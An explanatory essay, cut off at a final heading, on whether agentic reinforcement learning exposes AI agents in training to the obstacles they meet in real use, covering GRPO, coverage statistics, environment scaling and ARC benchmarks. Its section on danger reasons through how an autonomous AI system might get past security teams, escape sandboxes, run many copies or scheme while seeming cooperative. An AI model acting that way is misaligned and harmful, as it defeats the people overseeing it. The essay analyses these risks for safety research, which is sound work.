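# Whether agentic reinforcement learning brings real-world obstacles into the training distribution

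## What agentic reinforcement learning is and what it means to cover an obstacle

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model acts over many steps in a software environment, a grader scores the outcome, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. AI companies began with mathematics and coding problems that have checkable answers. They have since added tasks involving websites, spreadsheets and office software, according to Barber and Denain's article for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

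A model in agentic reinforcement learning runs into many obstacles. Researchers disagree about whether these are the same obstacles an agent meets when it works on its own in the world. If they are, the agent needs little adaptation, which here means working out, within one attempt, how to handle a situation for which training gave it no ready response. The answer matters for how useful agents can be and for dangerous autonomy, in which an AI system pursues harmful ends over a long period without human help and against human wishes.

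Suppose a user asks an agent to install a data-analysis program on a server. Halfway through, the installation stops with an error about a missing library. The agent looks up which package supplies the library and tries to install that package, but lacks permission. It could look for a version that needs no special permission, or ask the user for access. An obstacle is anything that stops the agent's current plan from working, so the missing library and the missing permission are both obstacles. An agent that met hundreds of halted installations in training may have learned how to respond to both.

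Agents do a lot of this kind of work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. More than 45% of the agents' actions were shell commands, which are typed instructions for moving files, running programs and installing software.

### The training loop

The environment is the software the agent acts in during training, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping site. A task is a goal within that environment, together with a grader that scores the outcome. For example, the goal might be to fix a bug in a program, and the grader might run tests and check whether they pass.

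A round of training begins when the training system draws a task, sets up a fresh copy of the environment and gives the model its instructions. The model chooses an action, the environment carries it out and returns the output, and the model reads the output and acts again. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches its step budget, which limits how many actions or tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) it may use. The grader then scores the result, often as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An episode is one complete attempt, from the first action to the score.

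The system runs the same task many times from the same starting state. This requires a replayable environment, meaning one the system can reset and use for many attempts in parallel. The share of attempts that succeed is the task's pass rate. The system then performs a weight update, which adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actions in the better attempts more likely, and draws another task.

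In earlier reinforcement learning for language models, the model received a prompt, gave one response and got one score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the agentic version as a decision problem with many steps and partial observation. The agent on the server sees the error message but not the whole state of the machine, and each command it runs changes what it will face next.

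In symbols, training tries to maximise the expected score

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a task drawn from the collection $D$, $\tau$ for an episode that the model $\pi_\theta$ produces on that task, and $R(\tau)$ for the episode's score. The range of situations met in training, and how often each occurs, is the training distribution. It depends on $D$ and also on the model, because the model's own actions decide which situations it gets into. An obstacle that never arises in any episode adds nothing to $J$. Training puts no direct pressure on the model to handle it, and any skill the model has there must come from somewhere else.

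### How a group of attempts becomes a lesson

A score of 1 or 0 has to turn into a change of weights. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The method it modified trains a second model, of about the same size as the first, to estimate how good a score to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares attempts at the same task with one another. If the system makes $G$ attempts with scores $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of attempt $j$ is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

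$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, with limits on how much one update can change the model. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to agents, using the same advantage for every action in an episode.

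*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question. If one attempt succeeds, the mean score is 1/64 and the standard deviation is about 0.124, so the success gets an advantage of about +7.9 and each failure gets about −0.13. If 32 succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. For pass-or-fail scores, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that a success gets an advantage equal to the square root of the ratio of failures to successes.

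A rare success therefore has a large effect on the update, which should help agents learn from rare obstacles. But the rule uses only the counts of successes and failures, so an attempt that got past the broken installation by luck gets as much weight as one that found the cause. Every action in the episode also shares the same advantage, so the update reinforces the six useless commands that came before the fix. It takes many episodes with varied details to separate the fix from the irrelevant actions around it.

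### A formula for coverage

Coverage is how far the obstacles met in use were also met in training, often enough to be learned. The easier half of that definition is being met at all. Let obstacles come in types, numbered $i$. Type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the obstacles that agents meet in use, and it appears in a share $q_i$ of training episodes. If training runs for $N$ independent episodes, the chance that type $i$ never appears is $(1-q_i)^N$. The expected share of obstacles in use that training never showed is then

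$$U=\sum_i p_i\,(1-q_i)^N$$

This generalises an old result in statistics. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) covers the case in which $p_i$ and $q_i$ are equal, as when a biologist samples fish from a pond and asks how likely the next fish is to belong to a species not yet caught. AI training requires treating the two shares separately, because $p_i$ depends on the world, while the people who build the environments largely determine $q_i$. They can make a rare obstacle common in training or leave out a common one. An obstacle that makes up 1% of those met in use but never appears in training ($q_i=0$) contributes its full 1% to $U$ however long training runs.

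With a million episodes the numbers come out as follows. The last column asks for five meetings, an arbitrary stand-in for "often enough".

| Share of training episodes with the obstacle | Expected meetings | Chance of no meeting | Chance of fewer than five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% | 99.6% |
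| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% | practically 100% |

In a million training episodes, an obstacle that occurs once in 10,000 episodes turns up about 100 times, while one that occurs once in 10 million has only about a 10% chance of turning up. One obstacle that rare hardly matters, but 10,000 of them might. If each makes up one in a million of the obstacles met in use, together they make up 1%, and about nine tenths of them never appear in training.

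The formula overstates the chance of meeting some obstacles because it treats episodes as independent, while GRPO runs them in groups that share a task. At 64 attempts per task, a million episodes cover only 15,625 task draws. A network failure can affect any single attempt, but a missing library is part of the task, so all 64 attempts run into it. If 1 task in 10,000 has a missing library, training will draw such a task about 1.6 times on average, with a 21% chance of never drawing one. For obstacles that are part of the task, $N$ should therefore be the number of tasks drawn rather than the number of episodes.

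How fast $U$ shrinks depends on the rare types. When training matches real use and there are $n$ types, Berend and Kontorovich prove that the expected unseen share after $N$ draws is at most $n/(eN)$, with $e\approx 2.718$. For 100,000 types and a million draws, that is under 4%. They also prove that no general guarantee exists when the number of types is unlimited, because for any rate of decline, however slow, there is some distribution for which the unseen share declines more slowly. A large number of episodes therefore doesn't show that the unseen share is small unless one also knows how much of the trouble in the world comes from rare types.

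There is a little evidence on that for coding agents. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find and describe the failures in about 5,000 of the *SWE-chat* sessions, then grouped the descriptions into 538 categories. They drew sessions at random and tracked the chance that the next one would contain a failure from a category not yet drawn. This chance started at about 0.15, the overall failure rate, because every failure is new at the start. It fell slowly, and their method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that it was below 0.1. This suggests a long tail, though failures include only the obstacles the agent didn't overcome. The categories were also very fine, with 538 for at most 1,033 failed sessions, and coarser ones would have made the chance fall faster.

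Any measure of coverage depends in this way on how situations are divided into types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measure the share of situations met in use that appear in the data fewer than a set number of times. Using recordings from wearable motion sensors, they first treated 14 activities as the types, then split them by tilt and intensity into 78. The under-covered share rose even though the data had not changed. A claim that training covers 99% of obstacles, or 50%, therefore can't be interpreted without a definition of what counts as one type.

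### Why meeting an obstacle is not yet learning it

Suppose the task with the missing library does come up. With a pass rate of $p$, the chance of at least one success in $G$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^G$. For 64 attempts, that chance is about 73% at a pass rate of 2% and about 6% at a pass rate of 0.1%. In the other 94% of groups at the lower rate, every attempt scores 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, and the model's 64 encounters with the obstacle contribute nothing to the weight update. With 8 attempts per task, also a common setting, the two chances drop to 15% and 0.8%.

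Researchers have encountered this repeatedly. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes it for agents that use tools, but most of the measurements come from open models on mathematics and similar reasoning problems. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run with 64,000 problems and 8 attempts at each, in which the model produced no correct attempt on many problems for long stretches of training.

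The usual response is to throw such groups away. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and several universities, discards every group in which all attempts succeed or all fail, and keeps drawing tasks until the batch is full. Adding this step raised its score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter steers training towards tasks of middling difficulty, and proposes making more attempts at the hard ones instead. This objection matters for coverage because the filter removes the obstacles that the agent cannot yet get past.

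Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this point in a deliberately artificial setting. They rewarded small open models for producing one exact film quotation, with no credit for coming close. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned the behaviour after about 40 steps without progress, while another that started at about 0.5% never did. The two models also differ in size, which may have affected the result, but the team also changed the starting probability of individual models by first training them towards or away from the quotation. Models trained towards it learned quickly, and those trained away from it failed. With partial credit, a score that rises as the output gets closer to the target, reinforcement learning can teach behaviours that the model almost never produces at first.

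The people who build tasks for AI companies seem to use similar numbers. Several of the 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed want a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One would still include some tasks with a pass rate of 0%, because these become learnable after the model has improved on others. For example, an agent that learns to read error messages on easy installations may start to succeed occasionally on hard ones, and can then learn from those too. Supplying the beginning of a solution also makes many otherwise hopeless problems learnable, according to *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026).

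How much a meeting can teach thus depends on what the model could do beforehand. On one prominent view, which *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises, reinforcement learning mostly makes more likely the successful behaviours that a model already has from pre-training, its first and longest phase of learning, on large amounts of text. If that is right, the formula above misses something in the agent's favour, because an agent may handle an obstacle that no training episode contained if the text it learned from explains what to do. (Some of this literature, including *The Coverage Principle* (2025), uses "coverage" for the probability that a pre-trained model already gives to good responses. Here the word always refers to obstacles.)

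### How new is a new obstacle?

An obstacle can be "unseen" to different degrees, as the installation example shows. The agent may face the same obstacle it saw in training, such as the same program halting on the same missing library, and the remembered fix works. It may face a new instance of a known type, such as a different program that lacks a different library and prints a differently worded error. The remembered fix then fails, but the method for finding a fix still works. Or it may face a new type of obstacle. For example, the installation may halt because someone else with access to the server does not want the program there and keeps deleting its files, in which case looking up packages will not help.

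The line between a new instance and a new type is not sharp. A workable test is whether the response learned in training still works once the details change. Li and colleagues allow for a similar rule, under which a failure counts as new if existing fixes for earlier failures would not deal with it.

Experiments usually measure transfer, which is slightly different from covering an obstacle. Transfer is improvement on held-out environments, which researchers keep out of training and use for testing. Liu and colleagues distinguish small changes of environment, such as shopping on eBay after training on Amazon, from large ones, such as going from shopping to mathematics. They point out that much of the reported evidence for generalisation concerns small changes. Even a large change of environment need not bring a new type of obstacle, since an unfamiliar website can present a familiar problem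 such as an expired login. New types of obstacle also appear in familiar environments, such as an ordinary code repository.

Four views differ on how much of autonomous work falls under each of these headings and what an agent needs to cope with it. The first is that enough varied training environments will cover nearly all the obstacles that matter, leaving mostly new instances of known types. The second is that autonomous work keeps producing new types, and that abstraction benchmarks measure the ability to adapt to them. These benchmarks use unfamiliar puzzles or games so that prior knowledge helps little. The third is that many real situations cannot be rehearsed at all, because nobody can reset a live negotiation or a determined opponent and try again 64 times. The fourth is that training teaches the agent a troubleshooting routine (read the error, isolate the cause, try an alternative)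 that also works on new types, so it does not need to have met the particular obstacle before.

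## The view that enough training environments will cover the obstacles

In June 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of the company Mechanize gave the clearest statement of this view in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They compare reinforcement learning (RL) with the language models that preceded GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Before GPT-3, developers trained a model on general text, then trained it again on a smaller set of examples for each job. GPT-3 could pick up many jobs from a few examples in its instructions, and it often did them better than the specially trained models.

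Barnett and colleagues think RL is still at the earlier stage. Companies train models on narrow sets of tasks, and the resulting skills break down quickly outside the training settings. They expect the field to move to training across thousands of diverse environments, which they think will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

Breadth should have this effect because it makes memorising less useful. An agent that practises on one installer can do well by memorising that installer's quirks, but as the number of installers grows, a general method for finding out why software won't install eventually scores better than any stock of remembered fixes. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) had made the general claim a month earlier, in *How to fully automate software engineering*, that poor generalisation is "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". They compare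 the situation to training GPT-4 on all the text data available in 1980, which would have been far too little however much computing power one had.

The three have a commercial interest in this view, since Mechanize builds RL environments and sells them to the leading AI companies. But they give numbers in their essays that readers can check, and they concede a good deal.

### How much practice the bet requires

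Barnett and colleagues measure how much practice material a training run contains by the time people would need to do its tasks once. The calculation starts with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. If each problem takes a person five minutes, the full set takes 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of nonstop work.

R1's reinforcement learning used about $6\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. To match what companies were spending on pre-training their best models, the figure would have to rise to about $6\times10^{26}$. If the number of attempts per task and the number of passes through the tasks stay the same, the practice material has to grow in proportion:

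$$6\text{ years}\times\frac{6\times10^{26}}{6\times10^{23}}=6{,}000\text{ years}$$

They estimate that the requirement is on the order of 10,000 years, but admit that they have little data on how many attempts and passes future runs will use. Ten times as many attempts at each task would cut the requirement to a tenth. For comparison, they cite estimates that Windows Server 2008 and the game GTA V each took around 10,000 years of human work. Writing out the text GPT-3 learned from would take a person tens of thousands of years.

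This is an estimate of how much material a company needs in order to use that much computing power on RL. To judge how much practice makes an agent good at unfamiliar tasks, the essay relies on the analogy with GPT-3. The analogy is imperfect because a model learning from text gets a correction at every word, whereas an episode may give it a single score at the end. Ten thousand years of tasks could therefore teach it much less than as many years of text.

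The total also says little about coverage until one knows how long the tasks are, because an obstacle built into a task needs many different tasks to turn up often. The same 10,000 years can take very different forms:

| Length of each task for a person | Number of tasks in 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Five minutes | about 1 billion |
| Eight hours | about 11 million |
| A working month (160 hours) | about 550,000 |

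With a billion short tasks, an obstacle that occurs in one task in ten million would appear about 100 times. If the tasks were month-long projects, there would be fewer of them than there were mathematics problems in R1's training. Each project would contain many more obstacles than a short task, but these would tend to be related, since all the work in one project involves the same few programs.

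Mechanize's later advice points towards the bottom of that table. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* for fewer and richer tasks. Tasks generated in bulk by program are less varied and give weaker signals, but running a model on them costs as much as running it on good ones. They had in mind tasks like running a mock online shop or debugging a large system under heavy load, and expected companies soon to pay a few thousand dollars for each. At that price, 11 million day-long tasks would cost tens of billions of dollars, which puts this advice in some tension with the first essay's call for an enormous volume of practice.

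### Replication training

Pre-training never had this supply problem, because people had already written the text. Barnett and colleagues suggest that existing software can supply training tasks in the same way. In what they call replication training, the model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The grader compares the copy's behaviour with the original's. The first targets would be simple command-line tools, such as those that implement obscure encryption methods. Websites, professional software and games would follow.

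They hope this will teach models to read instructions closely and carry them out without errors. They also hope it will teach the skills that matter most for obstacles: noticing and recovering from earlier mistakes, working steadily through a task that would take a person a month, and persisting when the work gets hard instead of settling for a result that only looks good enough. This is plausible. Suppose the model writes 10,000 lines of an encryption tool and the output is wrong because of a mistake in line 3,000. A program that only looks right gets no reward, so training reinforces the attempts in which the model went back and found the mistake.

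The same strictness means that the model learns nothing from a long task if no attempt gets it exactly right. To partly address this, Erdil and colleagues suggest training the model first on records of professionals doing the work, so that it succeeds some of the time when RL begins. Setting single features of a program as tasks, which the June essay also allows, would help too.

Replication would give a model a lot of practice with its own bugs, misread specifications and tools that misbehave, but almost no practice with other obstacles. The original program doesn't change halfway through, the specification states what the customer wants, and the model doesn't need to get approval for anything or ask a system administrator for access.

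Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests take a lot of engineering to write, and that exact copying is rare in ordinary software work, although it does come up when a company moves an old system to a new platform. They also doubt that replication training will be enough to automate all labour, because even sophisticated AI coders "won't necessarily be competent at high-level management and agentic planning" outside narrow software domains. This doubt matters for the argument about danger below, since an AI system operating alone for months would have to manage and plan.

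### The same bet inside AI companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, draws the same lesson from GPT-1 and GPT-2 in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Amodei recalls that GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of text, which he thinks was mostly fan fiction, and did poorly on other kinds of text. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which learned from a broad collection of web pages. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression that it had never seen before. Amodei expects RL to generalise in the same way as training expands from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

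The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why anyone would build environments to teach a model to use Slack if models will soon learn such skills as they work. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants the model to generalise from a large body of practice data, as it does from text in pre-training, rather than to learn particular skills.

This view has two versions. The first is that training will include nearly every type of obstacle that matters, so models will have little left to adapt to. The second is that broad training will make models good at adapting, so it won't matter much what the training left out. Amodei and Mechanize mostly argue for the second. It is the more ambitious claim, and it could be false even if the first were true, since an agent might handle every common software fault well and still be unable to handle an uncommon one.

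In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel (2026) describes the laboratories as betting that training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments will give models general problem-solving skills, such as making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Patel, an investor in Mechanize, doubts that this approach extends to domains where nobody can build a replayable environment.

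Two Chinese developers have reported results that support this view. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* (2026) attributes the model's post-training gains over the previous generation mainly to scaling up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". As evidence, it reports that the model's average rank on five agent benchmarks improved as the number of environments grew. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it left its training methods essentially unchanged and focused on the tasks. It credits "essentially all of the observed gains" to the scale, diversity and checkability of its tasks and environments.

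These statements are good evidence of what the developers believe and spend money on, but weaker evidence of generalisation. DeepSeek kept its method fixed, so the method is unlikely to have produced the gains, but computing power grew along with the tasks and may explain some of them. Readers also can't tell from a higher benchmark score whether the agent met new types of obstacle or new instances of familiar ones.

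DeepSeek's experience contradicts one of Mechanize's predictions. Erdil and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that within about a year companies would favour tasks handcrafted by full-time experts over cheap automation. A year later, DeepSeek was having models build the tasks, attempt them, inspect them for errors and repair them. However, its tasks start from real work sessions and public code, so they are richer than the template-based tasks Mechanize mostly had in mind.

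None of this is likely to amount to a "GPT-3 moment". In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, Ryan Greenblatt expects better environments to sustain roughly the existing rate of progress, and thinks a sudden jump is possible but unlikely.

### From coverage to danger

Mechanize's essays are about automating work, but training that covers the obstacles a software engineer meets may also cover most of those a harmful AI system would meet. No published work seems to make the whole argument, so the following is a reconstruction.

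1. An AI system operating on its own, even for harmful ends, meets mostly ordinary technical and administrative obstacles, such as failed installations, expired logins, account forms and spending limits.
2. Agentic RL covers these obstacles densely, meaning that each common type comes up many times and in many variations.
3. Dense coverage is enough for competence. An agent that has often practised on a type of obstacle can deal with new instances of it.
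4. So weak adaptation is only a weak barrier to dangerous autonomy.

Amodei comes closest to the reconstructed argument's conclusion. In the interview with Patel, he suggests that perhaps all the safety and national security implications of powerful AI could arrive without continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while it works. But he also thinks that models already adapt well within a single session. The reconstructed argument goes further, since its conclusion is that an agent could be dangerous even if it also adapted badly within a session.

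The argument for **Premise 1** is that most work, even by very able people, consists of routine steps and variations on familiar problems, and that a harmful project needs servers, accounts and payments just as a harmless one does. But people will try to stop a system that acts against their wishes, and unlike a missing library, they will respond to what it does. A security team that sees its first measure fail will try a second. Records of ordinary coding sessions don't show how much this matters, because the users in those sessions want the agent to succeed. The relevant evidence comes from incidents in which agents broke out of test environments, and from evaluations in which agents have to copy themselves, obtain money or get past active defenders.

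**Premise 2** looks much stronger in late 2026 than it did when Mechanize began making its case. In May 2025, Erdil and colleagues called the existing environments rudimentary and compared training in them to learning software engineering without internet access, virtual machines, or the ability to work with more than two people at once. DeepSeek now collects cases in which its models fail its employees, rebuilds the tools, user behaviour and conditions that led to each failure, and trains on the reconstruction. For coding, it also selects real sessions in which a model did badly. Selecting for failures deliberately makes troublesome obstacles common in training, which random sampling of tasks would not do.

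Builders can also add obstacles to existing environments. *EnvHarness* (Lee, 2026) argues that most environments stay the same whatever the agent's weaknesses. It wraps an environment in software that changes how the environment behaves but keeps the original grader. A second program examines the agent's attempts, identifies its weaknesses and writes changes that target them. Qwen, Alibaba's model-building team, has trained a language model to simulate environments, and reports that training agents in the simulation, with disturbances the team can adjust, works better than training them in real environments.

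The coverage may still be patchy. DeepSeek has needed millions of sandboxes (sealed-off software environments) at once for training, but the number of different tasks was probably far smaller, since agents make many attempts at each. DeepSeek also uses a coding project only if it runs inside a container (a self-contained package of software) and a program can check the result. This probably excludes much work that depends on live outside services or on someone's approval. The LessWrong forum post *Some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training* adds that real systems have a dozen services that depend on one another and break in different ways. On this view, an agent that practises in clean environments with one broken part mostly learns to solve practice environments.

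Training may cover some of the obstacles an agent would face in trying to escape. DeepSeek lists containing misbehaviour by increasingly capable agents among the main difficulties of running its sandboxes. In some episodes, agents presumably run into the sandbox's barriers, though an agent would learn to get past them only if doing so raised its score.

**Premise 3** requires less generalisation than Amodei hopes for, because it concerns only new instances of known types. Lee's results fit it well, as reshaped environments improved scores by up to 9.0 percentage points on task instances the agent had not trained on. There is also some evidence of wider transfer. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model by RL on synthetic agent tasks alone, and the model improved substantially on three separate tool-use benchmarks.

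DeepSeek's newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, provides rougher evidence. It matches the best closed models on standard agent benchmarks and, by the company's estimate, can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, but it still lags on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. One would expect this pattern if a model's competence depended on what its training environments covered. However, the model is also smaller than some of those it trails, and smaller models tend to know less.

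The best-known evidence against premise 3 comes from the board game Go. Programs that had played enormous numbers of games still lost to adversarial policies, players trained to exploit one particular opponent's mistakes. All that practice had left weaknesses that ordinary opponents rarely found.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if all three premises are true, the argument can still fail because of the word "mostly" in the first. Suppose that 1% of obstacles are of a type absent from training, that the agent fails on all of those and no others, and that a single failure ends the operation. The chance of getting through 100 obstacles is then $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For 1,000 obstacles it is about 1 in 23,000. On these assumptions, weak adaptation would be a strong barrier to long operations even if most obstacles were ordinary.

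The assumption that one failure ends the whole attempt is probably too strict. An agent that can't open an account with one hosting company can try another. If it can get around nine out of ten unfamiliar obstacles this way, only 0.1% of all obstacles stop it, and its chance of getting through 1,000 rises to about 37%. Many copies of the agent could also try independently, and a harmful operation might need only one of them to succeed. The conclusion therefore depends on how often a new type of obstacle blocks every route, and on whether a failed attempt alerts people who can stop the other copies.

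*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* (2026), another LessWrong post, reaches the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. It distinguishes crystallised intelligence, built from patterns in training data, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about what is new. The post argues that language models have much more of the first, and that their weakness in the second is great news for safety while it lasts, because successful scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims while seeming cooperative, might need very good general reasoning. This argument rejects premise 1, since hiding from people who are actively looking is not an ordinary administrative obstacle. The author is tentative, giving only about a 20% chance that the weakness seriously slows AI progress, and expects more data-efficient methods to remove it eventually.

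One commenter on the post suggested that training on diverse agent tasks may itself teach an agent rules of thumb for exploring a new situation and updating on what happens there. If so, the combination the danger argument describes, dense coverage with weak adaptation, may not last long. The training that makes premises 2 and 3 true would also make the agent better at adapting, as Barnett and colleagues predict, and the barrier would weaken whether or not it was strong at first.

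## The view that new obstacles demand adaptation, which abstraction benchmarks test

Mechanize and Amodei expect broad practice to make agents adaptable. But the AI researcher François Chollet warned in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that practice can produce great skill with almost no adaptability. He wrote that developers can reach whatever level of skill they want by supplying enough training data or by building their own knowledge of a task into the system. Skill is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, which Chollet defines as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

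On this view, an agent that works alone will keep meeting obstacles nobody foresaw, and its performance in training is a poor guide to how it will cope. A better guide would be a test whose tasks neither the system nor its developer could prepare for. Chollet built such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, and it has had two successors. The best model now scores above 95% on all three. Either models have learned to adapt, or developers have found a way to prepare them for these tests too.

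### How training data can buy skill

Chollet's simplest example is a lookup table that pairs situations from a video game with good responses. In a new situation, the program copies the response stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, it could play any video game well. But it can handle only situations close to a stored one, and adding entries doesn't let it handle situations any farther away.

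Suppose two agents have each practised on 10,000 halted installations. One has in effect stored 10,000 fixes, while the other has learned to find out why an installation stopped. They score equally well on installations like those in training and differ only when the obstacle is of a new type. If a person keeps deleting the program's files, for example, the first agent goes on installing packages. For Chollet, then, even a perfect record inside the training distribution is no evidence of how an agent will behave outside it.

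The argument is strongest for a table that can grow without limit. A model has a fixed number of weights, so success across a very wide range of tasks is some evidence that it has learned a general method. This supports Mechanize's case for breadth, though nobody knows how wide the range has to be.

Chollet cites the discouraging case of OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. But it had practiced only one game, so Mechanize could answer that it failed because its training lacked variety.

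### Intelligence as a ratio

Chollet also gives a formal definition. A system's intelligence over a range of tasks is, schematically, the average of the following ratio, with more weight on tasks that people value more:

$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. If two systems reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks, the one that needed half as much information scores twice as high.

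Generalisation difficulty is how much the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that worked in training:

$$GD=\frac{H(S\mid T)}{H(S)}$$

Here $T$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and $S$ is the shortest that does well enough in the test. $H(S)$ is the length of $S$, and $H(S\mid T)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ when given $T$. The generalisation difficulty is about 0 if the training solution already works in the test, and 1 if it is no help. The version in the intelligence formula also allows for whatever the developer built into the system. In these terms, the claim that training covers nearly every obstacle means that real work has a generalisation difficulty close to 0.

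Chollet illustrates the danger with points on a line. The training data has two points, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. Preparing for new situations can thus require a longer program than success in training does.

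Trained networks are much longer than the shortest possible program, though, because a language model also keeps what it learned in pre-training. No one can compute these quantities exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. The ARC benchmarks are a practical substitute.

### The puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver gets one new input grid and has to construct the output grid, including its size. The rules draw only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that objects persist. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old puzzles shouldn't help.

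In one of Chollet's examples, the input contains several small shapes, some of them repeated, and the rule is to pick the shape that appears most often. A solver might first guess that the rule is to pick the largest shape. If that fits the first pair of grids but not the second, the guess is wrong. Picking the most common shape fits every pair, so the solver counts the shapes in the new grid and draws the one that appears most often, which must be correct in every cell.

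ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but made the rules more complicated. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 in the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, now runs the benchmarks and an annual competition.

### The games

ARC-AGI-3 replaced puzzles with games in March 2026. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. It can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough for the agent to learn the basics, and later levels combine what it learned in earlier ones.

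One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to find out which keys move what, where the walls are and what happens on meeting a guard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played this game when it could also write and run code. The model began with a program to find routes through the maze, then added a second for the combat rules and a third to predict the patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen.

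The scoring rewards learning quickly. On each level, the organisers divide the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the agent needed, then square the result. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human gets a quarter of the credit. Only moves that affect the game are counted, so thinking and running code don't lower the score.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. When it reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people can solve each one, though a typical person would not finish them all.

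### Scores and costs in late 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a top score of 30.2% in late July, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% at the start of September. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with those Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* for the more restrictive of two test set-ups.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, listed score | ARC-AGI-3, Standard set-up |
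|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% | – |

The set-ups differ in what the model can remember. The Standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize prefers Standard for comparing companies, and thinks a future general AI should succeed under it. Provider Adapter seems fairer for judging whether an agent can adapt, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago and nobody deploying an agent has to remove that memory.

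GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers around $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. But in its Provider Adapter run at the highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

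### Why the scores rose

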